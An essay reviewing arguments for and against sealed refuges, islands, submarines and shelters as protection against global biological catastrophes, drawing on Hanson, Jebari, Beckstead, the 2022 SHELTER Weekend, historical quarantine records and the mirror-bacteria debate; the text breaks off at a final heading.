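# Refuges and shelters for surviving a global biological catastrophe

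## The case for building sealed refuges

In the study of global catastrophes, a refuge is a place designed to keep people alive through a disaster so that they can help civilization recover. A shelter is any protected space that people enter to survive a catastrophe, from a deep bunker to a filtered plastic tent, whether or not they are expected to help with the recovery. During the Cold War, governments dug many bunkers to keep officials and soldiers alive through a nuclear war, and Switzerland built them for ordinary citizens. Since the 2000s, a few researchers have called for a small, sealed, well-stocked community that could continue the species if everyone outside died.

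Much of the recent interest in refuges concerns disease. A global catastrophic biological risk is the risk of a natural, accidental or deliberate biological event that causes sudden, extraordinary and widespread disaster. This wording comes from Schoch-Spana and colleagues, whose definition, as quoted in *For the Good of the Globe*, also requires that the disaster exceed the combined ability of governments and the private sector to control it. *For the Good of the Globe* describes COVID-19, which caused around fifteen million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, as mild compared with what might still come. In *No Place to Hide?*, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) describe events that directly kill tens to hundreds of millions of people, or more, and then cause further deaths as hospitals, supply chains and harvests fail.

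Advocates of refuges care most about preventing the outcome in which everyone dies. If one counts only people now alive, going from 99 percent dead to 100 percent dead is no worse than any other one-point increase. But extinction also removes every later generation. Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, follows the astronomer Carl Sagan in reasoning that trillions of people may be yet to come if humanity lasts some ten million years, about the average for a successful mammal species. Someone who holds that only existing people matter will reject this argument. Jebari calls that a minority view, and adds that anyone unsure which moral theory is right should give some weight to theories that sum value over all lives, including future ones. On those theories, the case for preventing extinction looks overwhelming.

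### Survivors on either side of a threshold

None of this yet shows that a refuge would help. A refuge would help only if a catastrophe left humanity so close to extinction that a few more survivors could determine whether it recovered. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), a chapter published in a book the following year, the economist Robin Hanson tries to work out when that could happen.

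Hanson starts from the observation that many kinds of disaster seem to follow a power law. The chance of an event with severity above s in a given period is

P(S > s) = k · s^(−α),

where k is a constant and α describes how fast large events thin out. When α is below one, each doubling of severity cuts the frequency by less than half, so most of the expected deaths fall in the rare, enormous events. The estimates Hanson cites put α at 0.41 for deaths in war and at 0.26 for deaths from whooping cough and measles.

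No data exist for events that kill nearly everyone, so Hanson extends the curve under two different assumptions. The first is that people differ little in their ability to withstand a disaster. Deaths then rise with severity until they reach the total population, and an event either spares a great many people or kills everyone. With figures fitted to war deaths, this assumption gives roughly a one in a thousand chance of extinction each year. Refuges would be nearly useless because hardly any event would leave only a few survivors, so the only remedy would be to prevent large disasters.

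Suppose instead that people differ a lot, because some live far away, or have stores, or enjoy unusual health. Hanson models this as

1/D = 1/S + 1/T,

where D is the number of dead, S the severity and T the population beforehand. An event whose severity equals the whole population now kills half of it, and one 99 times as severe still leaves one person in a hundred. The yearly chance that everybody dies drops below one in three million, while the chance that fewer than a hundred people remain is about one in 500,000. Under this assumption a disaster can leave a population just above or just below what the species needs, and a refuge might tip it. Halving the number of survivors required would do as much good, by Hanson's figures, as making such disasters about 25 percent rarer. (Hanson also likens a cut in the requirement from a thousand people to ten to a fiftyfold drop in the disaster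 rate. The exponent that yields the 25 percent gives a factor nearer seven.) Hanson calls the whole exercise crude, and it is. Its use is to show what the case for refuges hangs on, namely how much people vary in their ability to survive.

Hanson imagines secret rooms deep in a mine, with supplies, a way to watch the surface and a way to block the entrance. A hundred survivors could not run an industrial economy, and perhaps could not even farm. Their machines would soon break, and their books would describe skills they could not use. They would have to retrace their ancestors' path, starting with hunting and gathering, so Hanson suggests staffing the refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, rotated in from a protected region where they keep practising their skills. The return to present levels of population and wealth might take up to twenty thousand years, a delay that Hanson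 thinks matters little on a cosmic scale.

The figure of one hundred deserves some suspicion. Hanson adopts it "somewhat arbitrarily" as a reference point for the minimum viable population, the smallest group that could repopulate the Earth without dying out, on the evidence that groups of about seventy people settled Polynesia and the New World. Jason Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) presents the number more firmly. Matheny credits Hanson with arguing that a permanent refuge for as few as 100 people would significantly improve humanity's chances, cites the same founder populations, and calls the thousands of years needed to repopulate the Earth a small setback compared to extinction. Beckstead's *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015) quotes this passage at length before arguing that refuges would add little. Matheny also knew of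 no self-sufficient, remote, permanently occupied refuge meant for a range of extinction events.

Founder populations are a biased sample, though, because geneticists can study only the small bands whose descendants survived. Those bands also arrived in healthy, well-stocked country. Hanson's own chapter mentions an estimate of about ten thousand as the minimum for a functioning sexual species, and warns that many thousands of survivors might be needed if they were scattered out of reach of one another. *Genetics in conservation management* (2014) revises conservation biologists' long-standing "50/500" rule, which calls for an effective population of 50 to limit inbreeding in the short run and 500 to keep the capacity to adapt. Effective population counts breeding individuals and is usually smaller than the headcount, so a refuge of a hundred people would be near 50 and far below 500. Hanson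 suggests storing genetic material, perhaps just a sperm bank, which could in principle reduce the required number to one fertile woman.

### Preparing for a disaster nobody has imagined

Karim Jebari, a philosopher at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, proposed a similar refuge for a different reason. Hanson's argument required some estimate of how often disasters of each size occur. Jebari is concerned with "black swan" extinction events, which ordinary probabilistic risk analysis cannot handle because nobody has foreseen them, so they can't be listed and assigned probabilities.

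Engineers face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Nuclear power plants tend to fail because of unanticipated circumstances, gaps in theory, heavier loads than expected, or human error, and their designers cannot reliably estimate the probability of these. They therefore give up some performance to protect against their own mistakes. One method is the safety factor, such as limiting a bridge that could carry 100 tons to 50, or 10. Humanity's large population and its spread over most of the Earth's land already provide something similar. Another method is the safety barrier, which prevents a failure or contains the damage whatever the cause. Each barrier should be sufficient alone, should not fail merely because another has failed, and should differ in kind from the others, as a fortress's moat, walls and secret exit did. Lifeboats follow the same logic, and Jebari sees an isolated, self-sufficient,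 continuously occupied underground refuge as a lifeboat for humanity.

This is a good reason to want some last barrier, but a weaker reason to want a sealed refuge in particular. Since the argument makes no estimate of unforeseen disasters, it can't be used to estimate how many of them a refuge would stop. Jebari also suggests that every rich or middle-income country could afford a refuge, but the engineering rule about diversity is a reason not to build them all to the same design.

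Each refuge in Jebari's design would house about 150 people, the number that the anthropologist Robin Dunbar proposed as the limit on how many stable relationships one person can maintain. They would be between 18 and 40 years old, with roughly equal numbers of men and women, because a skewed ratio might increase sexual competition and friction. Frozen fertilized eggs would widen the gene pool. The site should be far from cities, in an area with little seismic activity, and over a confined aquifer that surface contamination cannot reach. It should also be near good soil for farming after the refuge opens, though Jebari admits that fertile land is rarely far from people. Provisions should last at least a few decades, with hydroponic crops and fish tanks for food. Growing crops under lamps takes too much electricity for diesel generators, so Jebari suggests small nuclear reactors, including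 a Toshiba design that needs no refuelling for thirty years.

Continuous occupation matters most against disease. A bunker that people run to in an emergency offers little protection from a pathogen that spreads before it causes symptoms, because someone may carry it in. Jebari would therefore keep the refuge inhabited at all times and change the occupants every year or so. Citizens would be drafted at random, as jurors are in the United States, and receive modest pay. Before entering, they would undergo psychological vetting and spend at least a few weeks in quarantine. A small permanent staff of engineers, doctors, psychologists and horticulturalists would join them.

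Jebari gives as much attention to the occupants' mental health as to the refuge's structure. Small groups in sealed places tend to suffer psychologically. The crew of Biosphere 2, a sealed research complex in Arizona, lived with short rations and low oxygen and reported depression, factions and poor communication. Jebari therefore recommends indoor gardens, ample space, an exercise schedule and, to prevent boredom, real work in maintenance, farming and medicine. Keeping the refuge sealed is a harder problem, because outsiders may try to break in and occupants may want to leave to find their families. Jebari considers a temporary automatic lock, triggered by a sign of catastrophe such as a collapse in the world's stock markets, or a rule that the refuge can be opened only by majority vote, but concedes that too little is known about how people would behave. The yearly rotations of occupants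 would at least provide some observations. However, the plan requires the location to remain a state secret, and Jebari does not explain how it could when 150 randomly chosen citizens go home from the refuge every year.

Jebari's nearest comparison for the cost of the refuge is an Ohio-class nuclear submarine, which has a crew of 155 and costs $2 billion. Even at ten times that price, the refuge would cost a small fraction of the roughly $700 billion Jebari estimates for a Moon colony of 80 people.

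Jebari and Hanson disagree about what a refuge should stock. Jebari wants solar cells, hydroponic equipment, manufacturing machines and databases of science and culture, and argues that survivors would need another way to rebuild industry because earlier generations have used up the easily reached coal and oil. Hanson expects the machines to rust and doubts that depleted resources would slow recovery much. Their disagreement affects whether a refuge should house engineers or foragers, and neither has tested their answer.

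### Cutting the refuge off from the surface

Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, set the highest standard of isolation in this literature. Their standard, surface-independence, requires a refuge to sustain itself without exchanging anything with the Earth's surface. Such a refuge could be underground, under water or in space. This isolation would guard against both the catastrophe and desperate or hostile survivors.

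A community cut off from the surface must supply its own food and get rid of its heat. Stockpiling food is simple but takes up space. Growing crops also refreshes the air but may make the refuge less independent of the surface. Baum and colleagues see most promise in synthesizing food chemically, which takes less energy than growing plants under lamps but makes eating less enjoyable. This drawback matters because they list pleasantness among the qualities of a successful refuge.

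Heat is the less obvious problem. Nearly all the electricity a refuge uses for lamps, pumps and cooking turns into heat, and the occupants' bodies give off more. This heat would dissipate on the surface, but underground it slowly warms the surrounding rock and the refuge. Venting it to the surface would solve the problem but break the refuge's isolation. Baum and colleagues propose spreading the heat through a larger volume of rock with networks of pipes, or building beside running groundwater or inside a glacier, where water or ice would carry it away. For refuges in space, where the obstacle is cost, they suggest adding the refuge to missions that governments or companies would fly anyway.

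### What sealed trials have managed

People have tried living in closed systems since the 1960s to prepare for space travel, and the results suggest how far existing practice is from a surface-independent refuge. The best-known attempt is Biosphere 2, which cost $200 million and enclosed 3.15 acres, according to New Space Economy, a website on the space industry. In September 1991, eight people sealed themselves in for two years. They grew most of their own food, but oxygen fell and carbon dioxide rose until the operators had to pump in oxygen from outside, which a refuge that depended on being sealed could not do. A second run, from March to September 1994, achieved complete self-sufficiency in food and oxygen, according to Universe Today's *Space and Sustainability*. That run lasted about half a year, while Jebari wants a refuge that can support nearly twenty times as many people for decades.

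The most recent trial at the site was much smaller. The Space Analog for the Moon and Mars (SAM) is a pressurized habitat for up to four people, built around Biosphere 2's 1987 prototype module. In October 2025 one team member, Matthias Beach, spent two weeks sealed inside, the first week with 144 dwarf pea plants in four hydroponic racks. The University of Arizona's *Biosphere 2's SAM to become testing ground for next-generation space habitats*, from February 2026, reports that the plants at first turned every breath Beach exhaled back into breathable air. SAM (2025), however, reports that they only partly offset the carbon dioxide. The team had planned for a partial offset because driving the carbon dioxide level to zero would not have shown how much each plant contributed.

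Halfway through the trial, Beach harvested the peas and also opened the valves and ran a blower to bring the carbon dioxide back down to between 450 and 500 parts per million, so the module exchanged air with the outside. The team then watched the carbon dioxide climb for five days without the peas. The plants went to a laboratory for drying and weighing, and the team did not try to feed a person from them.

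This was a well-designed measurement, but as evidence for refuges it mostly shows how early the work is. If 144 plants cannot keep up with one man, 150 people would need more than 21,600 of the same plants for their air alone, and somebody would have to keep them alive. Keeping plants alive is hard even with the door open. SAM (2026) reports that in the crop studies behind the trial, the researchers threw out two six-week runs after the air conditioning failed and a carbon dioxide regulator could not cope. A refuge need not rely on plants for air, and the SAM team has also built a mechanical scrubber modelled on the one in the International Space Station. A refuge meant only to keep out a pathogen could take in outside air through good filters, which is far easier than recycling all of its air. The trials are therefore evidence against complete surface-independence more than against refuges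 in general.

### The revival of 2022

In a case study summarized in the Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022), Seth Baum and the geographer Vanessa Adams treat China and Western Australia as successful refuges during the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, and conclude that a refuge may not need to be remote or exotic. Both were whole societies that used border controls to hold off a virus that spread between people, and neither was built to outlast the rest of the world.

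That same year, purpose-built refuges returned to the agenda of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Ethan Alley included refuges in a list of biosecurity projects. They thought most of the projects could each cut catastrophic biological risk by more than about 1 percent of its current level. Their refuges resemble Jebari's, with teams cycling in and out after extensive testing that does not depend on knowing which pathogen to look for, so that some part of humanity is always in what they call "preemptive quarantine". Many people think a self-sustaining settlement on Mars would substantially reduce biological risk, they write, but the same equipment on Earth would provide almost the same protection for much less money. They guessed that each bunker would cost $100–300 million, based on what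 they describe as a shallow investigation, without expertise in logistics.

Snyder-Beattie and Alley add a possibility absent from Hanson and Jebari, that people inside might develop and deploy biological countermeasures during the catastrophe. Linch Zhang and Ajay Karpur, who were recruiting for a refuge project, listed three purposes a refuge could serve. The first was to give scientists a safe place to develop medical countermeasures, the second was to preserve people, information and materials for rebuilding after a collapse, and the third was to pass cosmopolitan values and ways of thinking on to whatever society came next, "assuming it is good to do so". They found all three plausible but emphasized countermeasures and values more than rebuilding, which had been the main argument for refuges since Hanson.

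The change affects what the building needs. A laboratory developing a vaccine is useful during a disaster, while there are still people outside to receive it, whereas Hanson's foragers are meant for the aftermath, when the occupants may be the only people left. Scientists need equipment, samples and a working link to the outside world, each of which weakens the isolation that Baum and colleagues value. Zhang and Karpur had not got far enough to settle such questions. They thought funders might be interested, but they had no chief executive, and they had about ten pages of technical requirements when they thought an architecture firm would need closer to forty.

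## The case that refuges would add little

Funders had considered and rejected refuges well before interest revived in 2022. The charity evaluator GiveWell paid Beckstead, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, for a short review of disaster shelters. GiveWell staff wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Improving Disaster Shelters to Increase the Chances of Recovery* (2014) that they found his pessimistic conclusion persuasive. They thought the world already had a good deal of shelter and found it hard to imagine a threat that would kill everyone except a few people in a bunker. The journal article that followed in 2015 gives the full argument.

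Beckstead argues that there is a distinctive reason to build a refuge only if three conditions hold: a global catastrophe occurs, the people in the refuge survive it, and they then have some advantage that lets them help civilization recover when the survivors outside could not manage alone. Beckstead does not estimate how likely the catastrophes are, and considers only whether the last two conditions could hold in each one.

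### Sorting the catastrophes

Many proposed disasters are so destructive that a refuge would not help. Alien invaders, runaway AI, self-replicating nanomachines or a physics experiment that destroyed the planet would kill people in a bunker along with everyone else. Beckstead calls these "overkill". He calls earthquakes and hurricanes "underkill", because they leave enough people and equipment to recover without a refuge. Hanson had counted both as possible global catastrophes by extending power-law curves to sizes nobody has observed. Beckstead replies that the earthquake curve cannot extend that far, because rock breaks under pressure before it can produce an earthquake much above magnitude 9.6. An earthquake of about that size struck Chile in 1960 without causing a global catastrophe. Climate change, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts do such lasting damage to the environment that waiting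 underground would not help much.

Many people would survive the initial effects of an asteroid impact, supervolcanic eruption or nuclear war but then face hunger. Beckstead doubts that the hunger would cause extinction, because humans survived the Toba eruption about 74,000 years ago and their ancestors survived many others like it. A refuge's food would also add almost nothing to the world's grain stores, livestock, fish and game. A refuge could matter if there were enough food for some people but not for all, and if fighting or fair sharing would otherwise leave everyone with too little. A secret, remote and well-stocked refuge might then be the only place where anyone ate enough to survive, though a grain elevator held by an armed gang might serve the same purpose.

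Beckstead expects that if society collapsed after a war or a pandemic, more than one person in 10,000 would survive, which today would mean over 800,000 people. Most houses, farms and mines would remain. The foragers and farmers Hanson wanted to put in a refuge would be a small minority of the surviving foragers and farmers.

The strongest reason to build a refuge would be a sole-survivor scenario, in which only the people inside refuges remain alive. Hanson, Matheny and Jebari all discussed how few people could repopulate the Earth, which matters mainly in this scenario. One of the two candidates Beckstead finds is the cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon whose casing would turn into long-lived radioactive cobalt that could, in theory, poison the whole planet for decades. According to the public record as of 2014, nobody had built one, and a 1950 analysis had already found it doubtful that the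 fallout would spread evenly enough to kill everyone. Ordinary nuclear war is not a candidate. A 1979 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment estimated that an all-out exchange would kill 35 to 77 percent of Americans and 20 to 40 percent of Russians in the first 30 days.

The other candidate is a pandemic engineered to kill all humans. Beckstead grants that this is conceivable but thinks infecting the most isolated people on Earth would take a special effort.

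### The people who are already isolated

To show how many such people there are, Beckstead lists places that already work as refuges, intentionally or not. The figures date from 2014 or earlier. Switzerland had 300,000 communal bunkers, with room for its 7.6 million people and a million more, and enough food for four and a half months. At least nine governments kept bunkers for their own officials. Radius Engineering, a private builder, had sold 1,100 shelters and estimated that 10,000 people had access to them. The United States had 59 nuclear submarines, which typically carried more than 100 crew and could stay under water for more than 90 days. According to the advocacy group Survival International, there were also more than 100 "largely uncontacted" peoples. Many of them lack resistance to common diseases, which suggests they have had little contact with outsiders, and they know how to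 live without modern technology.

The refuges on this list would protect less well against disease than they appear to. Governments built most of the bunkers for nuclear war, and people would enter them only after an alarm, when some might already be infected. Without the bunkers, only submarines on patrol and isolated peoples remain on the list. The US Navy did not allow women to serve on submarines until 2010, and even after that its crews included too few women to rebuild a population.

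If the isolated peoples are nonetheless enough, a pandemic could hardly cause extinction. The forum essay *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated* draws this conclusion from Beckstead's list and argues that effective altruists give biological risk too high a priority. Its author, who claims no expertise in biotechnology, leaves open whether some pathogen could contaminate the world's food. A commenter replied that many biosecurity experts think the subject too dangerous to discuss in detail in public. That makes the claim hard for outsiders to check.

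Beckstead concedes that refuges might offer something the list does not. Scattered survivors could have far more food, tools and skills in total than a refuge, yet fail to bring them together. A refuge would have them all in one place, with people ready to cooperate. Uncontacted peoples might also preserve the species without ever rebuilding an industrial society. Beckstead cites the historian Joel Mokyr's view that modern technology depended on a particular scientific and industrial culture that might never have arisen outside Europe. If Mokyr is right, survivors who already have that culture would be worth protecting, though even they might fail to rebuild. Beckstead still conjectures, without arguing it in detail, that ordinary biosecurity, nuclear security and work on emergency food production would do more good.

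### Disasters nobody has foreseen

Jebari's main argument was that a refuge would protect against disasters nobody has thought of, and sorting the known ones doesn't address it. Beckstead accepts that no one can prove Jebari wrong. But if refuges would help little in nearly every known catastrophe, it is natural to assume the same of unknown ones, which would also tend to kill too many or too few people for a refuge to matter, or to kill through hunger and collapse.

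Beckstead has the stronger argument, though by a smaller margin than the article suggests. For a refuge to be decisive, an unforeseen disaster would have to kill nearly everyone outside while sparing those inside, and not knowing what the disaster will be is no reason to expect that. But Beckstead generalizes from a list of dangers that a few authors had imagined by 2014, and many of them, such as supervolcanoes, are ancient. The two that came closest to a sole-survivor scenario were both weapons. If the surprises of the coming century are more likely to come from new technology than from geology, those two deserve more weight than the rest.

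Jebari seems to have moved some way towards Beckstead's position. Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, report that Jebari said at a 2017 workshop in Gothenburg that refuges would also matter for passing on culture and as gathering places for survivors, even if many people survived elsewhere. This is close to the coordination benefit that Beckstead had conceded.

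### The SHELTER Weekend

In August 2022, about 25 people with a professional interest in shelters met at Wytham Abbey, near Oxford, to consider how to keep a pandemic from killing everyone. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to a cryptocurrency exchange, had a lot of money to spend on such projects. In *Biodefense Shelters*, notes published years later, Vaniver calls the weekend a "successful failure" because the participants examined shelters, found that they had little value and mostly stopped spending money on them.

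Near the start, Vaniver asked who would live in a shelter or move their family into one, and nobody raised a hand. Staffing a refuge may still be possible. Submariners and Antarctic crews accept isolation for pay, and Jebari planned to draft people. But staffing will be expensive if even the refuge's advocates would not live there.

Vaniver also restated Beckstead's argument that some isolated places already serve as refuges. Pitcairn Island in the Pacific supports farming, and mutineers from HMS Bounty and their companions lived there for 18 years before the outside world made contact. On North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean, between 50 and 400 people violently keep strangers away. Most of the value lies in having the first refuge, so a purpose-built one would add less, but it could speed up resettlement. The Sentinelese might wait a very long time before resettling the Earth, whereas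 people who could read the old books and test whether the mainland was safe might do so thousands of years sooner.

Janne Korhonen, a Finnish researcher who wrote the meeting's report, was even more sceptical. Korhonen concluded that a shelter able to protect even a small group from an otherwise total catastrophe was probably infeasible for technical, psychological, social, political and economic reasons. Korhonen wrote that "the best lifeboat is the ship", meaning that the way to save civilization is to keep society working. Korhonen also argued that shelters for the rich and powerful might do harm. People who expect to survive a catastrophe have less reason to prevent it, which Korhonen calls an incentive hazard, and everyone else would lose some of their sense of solidarity. Korhonen thought these harms would almost certainly cancel any benefit. No measurements support this strong claim,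 and it applies much less to a refuge whose occupants a government picks by lot than to one that sells places.

Two strategies seemed to have the most support at the meeting. One was to harden facilities that could stop a disaster from growing, such as biomedical laboratories and factories that make medical products. The other was to support relatively isolated communities, or even create new ones, and help them resist biological threats. Korhonen stressed that such communities often have good reason to distrust outsiders who offer help, so the work would have to start from what the communities want.

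### A disease that gives no warning

A refuge is most useful against a disease that is already spreading when people first notice it. Jebari therefore wanted the refuge occupied at all times, in case a disease spread before it caused symptoms. The alternative is to quarantine newcomers long enough for any infection to become apparent.

Even a permanently occupied refuge has to change its crew. If a disease spreads unnoticed for T months and the refuge admits people once every R months, where R is longer than T, the chance that it admits people during the unnoticed spread is T/R. Vaniver gives the example of Pitcairn, where ships call about once a year. If the world took six months to notice a pandemic, the islanders would have about an even chance of hearing of it before the next ship landed. Jebari's refuge, which changes its occupants yearly, would face the same odds. A quarantine of q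 months before entry lowers the chance of exposure to (T − q)/R, because anyone still in quarantine when the disease is discovered can be turned away. With 40 days of quarantine and six months of unnoticed spread, the chance is still about 39 percent. These figures are upper limits on the chance of infection, because the newcomers might be healthy or a test might catch the disease. Two refuges that changed crews six months apart would do much better, because an unnoticed spread of less than six months could include only one of the changes.

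Quarantine has a long record, and its best-documented test on islands is the influenza pandemic of 1918–19. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) found information on border control for 11 of the region's 25 jurisdictions. Four had strict quarantine, meaning officials monitored all passengers and crew for at least a day before letting them ashore. The table compares these four with three others.

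| Jurisdiction | Border control | Arrival of influenza | Deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Five-day quarantine | 1920 | 0 |
| Tasmania | Seven-day quarantine | August 1919 | 0.81 |
| Mainland Australia | Seven-day quarantine | January 1919 | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | Seven-day quarantine of ships leaving Australia | July 1921 | Under 10 |
| New Zealand | No systematic control | About October 1918 | 7.4 |
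| Fiji | Quarantine only for people with symptoms | 1918 | 52 |
| Western Samoa | No strict quarantine | 1918 | 220 |

The two Samoas fared very differently in the 1918 pandemic. Fiji's failure is an example of the warning problem, because its officials let people ashore if they looked well. *Back to the Future*, a review of the lessons of 1918, explains that most maritime quarantines elsewhere failed because governments imposed them too late or infected people without symptoms got through.

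But New Zealand's death rate was fairly low without any systematic quarantine, so quarantine cannot explain all the differences. McLeod and colleagues suggest that immunity from earlier infections, poverty and crowding may also have contributed. The four strict quarantines only delayed influenza, which eventually reached all four places. The only parts of the South Pacific known to have escaped it were Fiji's remote Lau and Yasawa islands. Delay helped in 1918, perhaps because the virus had become milder. If a pathogen stayed lethal, a refuge would have to keep it out for as long as anyone outside could transmit it.

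COVID-19 showed that islands could still close their borders, although air travel had seemed to rule this out. By 2009, according to *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories*, commercial airlines served every Pacific island country and territory except Tokelau and Pitcairn, which made timely quarantine unrealistic for most of them. Jehn and colleagues report excess deaths during the pandemic of 64.8 per 100,000 people on islands and 194.3 elsewhere, and find that more democratic island nations ran more effective border controls. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* compares 36 island jurisdictions and finds lower excess mortality where strict border restrictions lasted longer. Length of closure and income per person together account for 58 percent of the variation. How soon an island closed had no significant effect. Low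 mortality may also have led to longer closures, since an island that had kept the virus out had more reason to stay closed than one that was already infected.

COVID-19 reached even small, remote groups in Antarctica. At least 1,000 people at 38 Antarctic stations stayed free of the virus through the winter of 2020, according to *An exploration of the political, social, economic and cultural factors*, a review of how regions responded to the pandemic. In December, the virus reached Chile's O'Higgins station, where it eventually caused 58 cases. *How the COVID-19 pandemic signaled the demise of Antarctic exceptionalism* (Liggett, Frame and colleagues, 2024) describes the outbreaks that followed. At Belgium's Princess Elisabeth station, 64 percent of a group of 25 vaccinated researchers tested positive a week into their expedition. At France's Dumont d'Urville station, 20 of 21 staff tested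 positive. Antarctic programmes had by then stopped trying to exclude the virus altogether, so these later outbreaks are a weaker test of isolation than the one at O'Higgins.

COVID-19 also broke out on ships despite testing and quarantine before departure. In 2020 the South China Morning Post reported that 57 of the 61 crew of an Argentine-based trawler, the Echizen Maru, had tested positive after 35 days at sea, although all of them had tested negative and spent 14 days quarantined in a hotel before they sailed. On one ship that anchored at Salvador, Brazil, in 2021, 60 percent of the crew had the virus despite testing before departure and quarantine for the unvaccinated. *COVID-19 outbreaks among crew members in non-cruise vessels anchoring in Salvador, Brazil* offers possible explanations, including insensitive tests, tests at the wrong time and people who broke quarantine. People who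 quarantine together can also infect one another in turn, so that the last of them is infectious when the quarantine ends. A virus that gets into a small closed group can then infect nearly everyone in it.

Some infections outlast any quarantine a refuge is likely to impose. In *An outbreak of common colds at an Antarctic base* (1973), Allen, Bradburne and colleagues report that six of 12 men on Adelaide Island developed colds after 17 weeks without outside contact. Laboratory tests found no cause, but the illness passed from man to man, and Allen and colleagues infer that a virus had persisted in the men or their surroundings. *Persistent parainfluenza virus shedding during isolation at the South Pole* (1981) did identify a virus. Throat swabs yielded parainfluenza throughout an eight-and-a-half-month winter, from people with and without symptoms, and illness broke out after 10 and 29 weeks.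 These infections were mild, and a deadly one would be harder to overlook, but they show that a crew can't be assumed free of infection because its members look healthy after a month or two.

### Islands and submarines as cheaper substitutes

If the value of a refuge is its isolation, it may be cheaper to adapt something that is already isolated. In *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, Turchin and Green propose nuclear submarines, which make their own oxygen and fresh water and release their heat into the sea. Their main example is the Ohio class, which Jebari also used to estimate the cost of a bunker. Each submarine carries 24 missiles weighing 59 tons each. If the navy replaced the missiles with food and supplies, a crew of 155 could last five years on five kilograms per person per day. Turchin and Green estimate that converting an old submarine would cost between $100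 million and $1 billion. As a cheaper first step, navies could include more women in the crews of submarines they already run, and put more seeds and textbooks on board.

The five-year limit is based on supplies. The longest known time under water is about three months, and Turchin and Green think a submarine could also go only about five years without an overhaul in port. They give such refuges only a 1 to 10 percent chance of ensuring human survival, depending on the catastrophe. Participants in the SHELTER Weekend rejected submarines because the vessels depend on supply chains that would fail.

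Turchin and Green also dispute Beckstead's view of pandemics. They argue that synthetic biology makes an artificial pandemic far more dangerous than a natural one, and that an artificial pandemic may become much more likely within twenty years. Their rough calculation for asteroids, however, supports Beckstead's sorting. About 97 percent of the impacts they consider would be too small for a submarine to matter, 3 percent would be in the range where one could help, and 0.1 percent would be too large. They warn that other catastrophes may follow a different pattern.

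Islands need less machinery, but Turchin and Green think only a few of the roughly one million on Earth would do. They look for one that is several thousand kilometres from large settlements, with fertile soil, high ground against tsunamis, a harbour and between 100 and 1,000 residents. They would prefer no airstrip, since aircraft bring disease. The islanders might also have to defend themselves against refugees who could be infected, which would be hard to do.

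Vaniver favours a farm on such an island. In countries that conscript both men and women, conscientious objectors could work there instead of doing military service. If each person served 19 months, a 40-day quarantine would take up only about 7 percent of their time, whereas someone who came for a month each year would spend longer in quarantine than on the farm. Vaniver thinks the farm would be cheap and worthwhile but would have very little effect on survival, and worries that without a manager who believed in the quarantine it would become an ordinary organic farm.

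In *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) propose protecting whole countries, which could preserve far more of a modern economy than 155 people in a submarine. They compared 20 sovereign island states, each with more than 250,000 people and no land border, in nine areas that included location, population and resources. Australia, New Zealand and Iceland were the most promising, according to the blog Global & Disaster Medicine. The ranking depends on which measures the researchers choose and how they weight them, and Boyd and Wilson describe it as an initial demonstration. They had not examined how fast each country could close its borders, whether a smaller island such as Tasmania would be a better choice, or what residents would think of their country being chosen. Jehn and colleagues later reviewed research on several kinds of global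 catastrophe and similarly found that Australia appeared resilient to the widest range, though no place was resilient to all of them.

Turchin and Green think islands could help against many kinds of catastrophe, including nuclear winter and radioactive contamination. For pandemics, they claim protection only against human-to-human transmission, which distance and isolation can stop. They list migratory birds, which can carry influenza and which border guards can't stop, among an island's weaknesses.

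## Shelters for many people against a contaminated environment

Remote islands and closed borders protect against diseases that people carry, but they do little against environment-to-human transmission, in which people catch an infection from contaminated air, soil, dust or water even if they stay far from one another. Valley fever spreads this way, through fungal spores in the soil of a few dry regions. Interest in shelters has revived since 2024 because of a hypothetical microbe that might spread this way almost everywhere.

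Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Mirror bacteria would be built from the opposite form of the main building blocks that all known life shares. Immune systems recognize invaders largely by binding to molecules on their surfaces, and they would often bind poorly to mirror-image molecules. Mirror bacteria might also resist the predators that limit ordinary bacteria, for the same reason. In the worst case, mirror bacteria would spread through the world's soil and water and kill people, animals and plants.

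In December 2024, 38 scientists described this danger in the journal *Science* and argued that nobody should create such organisms. Nobody has yet, but RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) estimates that scientists might be able to in ten to 30 years. In Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), the synthetic biologist John Glass says that almost everyone in the field agrees with the title. Scientists agree less about the law. Some are pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions, according to Cara's *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026), while others oppose a ban. A 2026 White House policy bars federal funding for mirror-life research. But *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, notes that no government has banned the research by law, and that Congress would have to act before the United States could control privately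 funded work.

If the scientists' warning is right, mirror bacteria weaken Beckstead's main argument against refuges. Beckstead expected isolated peoples to survive a pandemic, but the people of North Sentinel Island breathe unfiltered air and would be exposed to the bacteria. Mirror bacteria might instead belong among the disasters Beckstead called overkill, because a shelter would only postpone its occupants' deaths if the soil stayed lethal forever. A shelter would help if the contamination eventually fell, or if someone used the time to find a way of living with it. Some microbiologists might think the warning overstated. One commenter on a shelter proposal pointed out that several common antibiotics have no left- or right-handed form and should still work against mirror bacteria.

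### A plastic bubble with filtered air

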